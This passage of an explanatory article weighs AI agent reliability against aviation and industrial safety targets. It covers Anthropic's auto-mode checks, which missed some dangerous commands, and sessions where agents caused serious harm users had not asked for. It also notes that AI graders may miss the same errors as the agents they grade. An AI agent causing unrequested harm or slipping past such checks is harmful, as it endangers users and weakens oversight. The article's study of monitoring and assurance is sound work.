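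Anthropic sells the product, and its article doesn't report how often the automatic check blocked safe commands in this test. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Data from real use also favor auto mode, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the gap.

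When an agent asks for approval may matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. Many of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied began in the plan.

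Adding a human reviewer to the automatic check would have helped little in Anthropic's test. Testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. Together, auto mode and the testers would have missed 10.4% of the dangerous commands, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who examines one such change may well do better than a tester who has just approved 50 routine commands, but Anthropic didn't test that.

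## How reliable a critical system must be, and how that can be shown

A critical system, such as an airliner's controls or a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, is one whose failure could kill people or do other severe harm. Before an AI agent could run one without people, somebody would have to decide what failure rate is acceptable and then show that the agent meets it, which has usually been the harder step with complex software.

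### Targets set by severity

The worse a failure's outcome, the rarer engineers require it to be. The best-known scale comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner equipment, limits the average probability per flight hour of each class of failure.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
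| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators based the strictest limit on accident records. The International Federation of Airworthiness attributes about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours to aircraft systems. Regulators aimed for less than one in the same number of hours, assumed that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, and divided the allowance among those failures.

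Requiring a failure rate of one in a billion is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system failing at that rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the overall risk is higher.

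Besides limiting the probability of a catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause one, with very narrow exceptions. It also generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as evidence that the probability is low enough.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Factories, power stations and many other sites use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level limits the chance that a system fails when needed if it rarely has to act, as with an emergency shutdown, or the number of dangerous failures per hour if it acts often or continuously. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), puts the dividing line at one demand a year.

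The per-demand ranges below appear in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024). A poster from PR electronics, an industrial instrument maker, gives the same ranges and the hourly ones.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
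| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

For a shutdown system that faces one demand a year, the failure rates per demand and per hour differ by a factor of about 10,000, because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. If the system fails once in 10,000 demands, it lets through about one dangerous event per 100 million hours. Quoting the hourly figure as if it were per demand makes the system look about 10,000 times more reliable than it is.

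Official guidance isn't entirely consistent either. HSE gives one in a million as the lowest probability of failure per demand that anyone may claim under the standard, which is ten times stricter than the strictest end of the SIL 4 range. HSE wrote that text while parts of the standard were still in draft, so the standard's newer tables are the better guide.

Either scale could apply to an agent. The chance of failure per demand applies if the agent only closes a valve when it detects a gas leak, and the hourly failure rate applies if it adjusts the flow all day.

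### What trials without failure can show

Suppose a system has a chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If p were much above 3/n, that chance would be under 5%, so a clean record makes such a high p hard to believe. This gives a simple rule, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about

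p = 3/n.

A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can therefore put its risk below 1%, but not at zero.

By the same rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. A single failure during that time would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

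Per-demand targets are much easier to test than hourly ones. Thirty successes in a row are enough to show that a system is within the SIL 1 range, and 30,000 are enough for SIL 4. Showing the same two levels on the hourly scale takes 34 years and 34,000 years of running time.

### Why testing can't certify the safest software

Two papers from the early 1990s argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the strictest reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Seeing it fail once would take 10 billion hours of testing on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They noted that test budgets for such expensive systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

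Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no other evidence should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Strong evidence from other sources could justify more confidence, but that confidence would come mostly from that evidence, not the test.

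Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one control program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Xingyu Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor measure of a program's reliability.

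Very reliable software may be possible despite these arguments. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They argue that nobody could have known the exchanges would do so until they had been in use for a long time.

Airliners nevertheless depend on software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, aviation's one-in-a-billion target explicitly excluded software faults. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and allows manufacturers to rely instead on a disciplined development process, which must be stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. Manufacturers define every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify the design against them. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected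 that following good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable product, and that there was still little hard evidence of how well the practices work. It is doubtful whether this process can work for an AI agent, because nobody can list in advance what a language model should do in every situation.

### Redundancy, narrow limits and proof

One reply is to build several systems and let them outvote or replace each other. This works best when their errors are independent, as with voting among AI models. But Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with programs written by separate teams, the gain was much smaller than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, since measuring it would require the same impossible amount of testing.

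Engineers can also design the rest of a system so that its complex software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance from 1991 did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends a similar design for cars, in which a rigorously verified safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning runs alongside the AI and can prevent accidents by itself. Rabanser and colleagues point to systems that switch to a reduced but safe mode when they become too uncertain.

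This is the most promising reply for agents, but it works only where a simple device can detect danger. A pressure limit can stop an agent from opening the wrong valve, whereas no similarly simple rule can detect when an agent has misread a patient's notes and ordered a drug that is safe for most people but not for that patient.

Formal proof avoids the need for billions of test hours. But a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that the tools had improved, but complain that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Developers of an AI agent could prove that its scaffold never sends a payment above a set amount, but it would be much harder to prove that the model will choose the right invoice to pay.

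### Building confidence in stages

Another reply is to deploy a few closely monitored copies first and add more as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer of a self-driving car claims only that it will probably run without failure for a limited period. Few cars are on the road at first, so the total risk is small, and each period without failure supports a stronger claim about the next.

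*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for this approach. Repeating a full road test before every software update would cost too much, so the paper proposes that a developer release a car once there is enough evidence to expect it to meet its target, then use data from the road to confirm that it does. The proposal depends on the company having a robust safety culture, because it has to act on bad news about its own product.

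The first users and bystanders bear the risk while there is little evidence of how reliable a system is. Littlewood and Strigini say that society may choose to accept a less strict target at first, but should do so openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

Evidence of reliability also becomes weaker when a system or its operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to new driving conditions and completes 200 scenarios there without failure, which supports 84% confidence in its safety. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises that figure to only about 90%, and adding more of them has almost no effect. Changing the software raises the same problem. Developers replace the models behind agents several times a year,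 so an agent may never stay the same long enough to build up a record.

### The size of the gap for agents

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) estimates that running critical infrastructure without people would probably require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and no agent then available came close. The researchers who ran the reliability study sent this response to the US government in March. The range is their judgement, not an official standard, and the 14 models they had tested all came out before 2026.

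Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of its tasks, and the target is one task in 100,000 that ends with an error still in place. The share of errors that somebody or something must notice and repair is

1 − 0.00001/0.05 = 99.98%.

At most one error in 5,000 may remain. In the desktop tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about one error in three. The table shows how the required share depends on the error rate and the target.

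| Tasks with an error | Target: 1 in 1,000 | Target: 1 in 100,000 | Target: 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 99.98% | 99.999998% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.99999% |
| 0.1% | No repair needed | 99% | 99.9999% |

The fewer errors an agent makes, the smaller the share that must be repaired to meet a reliability target. An agent that errs in one task in 1,000 needs 99% of its errors repaired to reach one uncorrected error in 100,000 tasks. That repair rate is still far beyond the results in most tests of recovery, but it is no longer absurd.

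Several checks can together catch the required 99.98% of errors, even if no single check does. Three independent checks that each catch 95% would miss only one error in 8,000. But if just 1% of errors escape all three for a shared reason, such as an ambiguous instruction that every checker reads the same way, at least one task in 2,000 will still contain an error, which is 50 times the target rate.

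The calculation assumes that all errors matter equally, that each is repaired before it causes harm, and that checking never damages correct work. The last assumption is especially generous, because checks that caught every error but spoiled one correct task in 10,000 would still leave the agent short of the target.

### From benchmark scores to dangerous failures

A benchmark measures the share of tasks an agent fails, while a safety target limits dangerous failures per demand or per hour. The hourly rate of dangerous failures is the number of tasks per hour, multiplied by the chance of an unrepaired error in each task and by the share of those errors that are dangerous. At ten tasks an hour and one unrepaired error in 100,000 tasks, an agent leaves an error in place about once every 10,000 hours. If all of these errors are dangerous, the agent isn't reliable enough even for SIL 1. If one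 in 1,000 is dangerous, its failure rate is at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Most benchmarks don't measure the share of errors that are dangerous, which depends on what the agent controls.

An agent's reliability also depends on the mix of tasks it is given. Xingyu Zhao gives the example of GPT-4o, an older model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its reliability for a given user depends on which kind that user asks more often. Benchmark designers tend to choose hard tasks because they reveal weaknesses, which can make an agent look less reliable than it would be in routine work. A benchmark can also leave out the rare situation that causes an accident.

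Most benchmarks are also far too small to show the reliability a critical system needs. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 questions would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.8% on questions of that kind. Repeating each question five times wouldn't provide five times the evidence, because agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time. Time horizons can't show it either, because estimates of even the 99% horizon vary enormously depending on which curve is fitted.

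Showing a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 varied and realistic tasks without a failure. That may be feasible for some agents, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, giving the example of a system that receives one input a day and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input. Showing that it meets their target would take only 1.3 years of testing, compared with over a million years for a flight control system.

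But somebody would have to judge 300,000 results correctly. Littlewood and Strigini observed that as computers got faster, the main doubt shifted from whether enough tests could be run to whether the test setup and its verdicts could be trusted. An AI grader that overlooks the same errors as the agent would pass them every time, and a longer test would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

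Modest claims about a specific use are much easier to support. Zhao suggests one for an assistant that handles billing disputes: the 95% upper limit on serious failures must be below 2.5% of conversations for a named version and group of customers. By the 3/n rule, about 120 independent, representative conversations without a serious failure would be enough.

### Matching people, beating them or meeting a fixed target

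Some argue that a machine should be allowed to take over once it does at least as well as the people it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example. Human surgery is known to be quite failure-prone, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, and it could operate where a surgeon can't. In some jobs the human standard is low. HSE assumes that a plant operator who must respond correctly to an alarm will fail one time in ten in a well-designed system, and one time in 100 at best.

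Proving that a machine matches people can still take a very long time when serious accidents are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses one failure per 100 million miles as the average human driver's rate. By the 3/n rule, showing that a driverless car does at least as well would take 300 million miles without such a failure, more than the 271.3 million that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

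Others want the machine to be clearly better than people before it takes over. *Positive Trust Balance* warns that with so much uncertainty, a car released too early could cause more harm than human drivers, even if its developer expected it to cause less. Requiring a margin over human performance protects against that. It also allows for software faults that affect every copy at the same time, as one did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. But while the machine is held back to meet that margin, people go on having accidents that it would have avoided.

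Aviation sets a fixed target regardless of how well people would do. This makes sense when one failure can kill hundreds, and when existing automatic systems already do better than any person could. An agent that replaced a reactor's shutdown system would have to match that system, not a human operator. But a fixed target can keep out a machine that would save lives, and it gives little protection if nobody can check whether a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that a proposed British reactor design required its protection system to fail no more than once in a billion demands. That was 100 times stricter than the requirement at the earlier Sizewell B plant, but the ability to verify such figures hadn't kept pace.

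Comparing a system with people therefore seems reasonable where people do the job today and each mistake does limited harm, but it is a poor guide where a single fault could cause a disaster.

### The errors left for people

Many plans for automation keep a person in reserve for cases the machine can't handle. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult.

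Automation also leaves the operator less prepared to take over. Skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching may not know what state the plant is in when they suddenly have to step in. People are poor at staying alert for long periods when almost nothing happens. Simulators help, but instructors can't rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

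Suppose a control room receives 1,000 alarms a month and an agent deals with 999 of them. The operator who used to handle all 1,000 now gets only the one the agent couldn't resolve. They will probably fail on such alarms more often than they used to fail on average, even if they are as capable as before.

By HSE's figures, a human backup can add little reliability. An operator who fails once in ten demands reduces the failures that get through by a factor of ten, and the best operators reduce them by a factor of 100. Cutting a 5% error rate to one in 100,000 requires a factor of 5,000. The operator can help only if the agent or a monitor raises the alarm, so errors that agents fail to notice may never reach a person.

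If a manufacturer's safety analysis relies on the crew to recognise a problem and respond, the FAA requires the manufacturer to verify that they can. The FAA also counts a failure as hazardous if it overloads the crew so much that they can't be relied on, even if nobody is hurt.

### Rules for AI in aviation and medicine

The regulation behind the FAA's guidance covers almost any equipment on an airliner, so an AI system whose failure could be catastrophic would face the same targets, even though the guidance isn't about AI. Regulators have also begun to add rules specific to AI. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, building on 2024 guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices, asking manufacturers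 to report how well a device works in different groups of patients and how uncertain the results are, and to plan for monitoring after release. The draft doesn't set one failure rate for all devices, since the risk depends on what each device is for.

In early 2026, the US government was still gathering advice on general-purpose agents. In its response, Princeton University recommended that organisations set minimum levels of reliability that an agent must meet before it leaves testing, with higher minimums where no person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but the researchers consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also advised retesting agents regularly, because developers often update their models and each update can change an agent's reliability.
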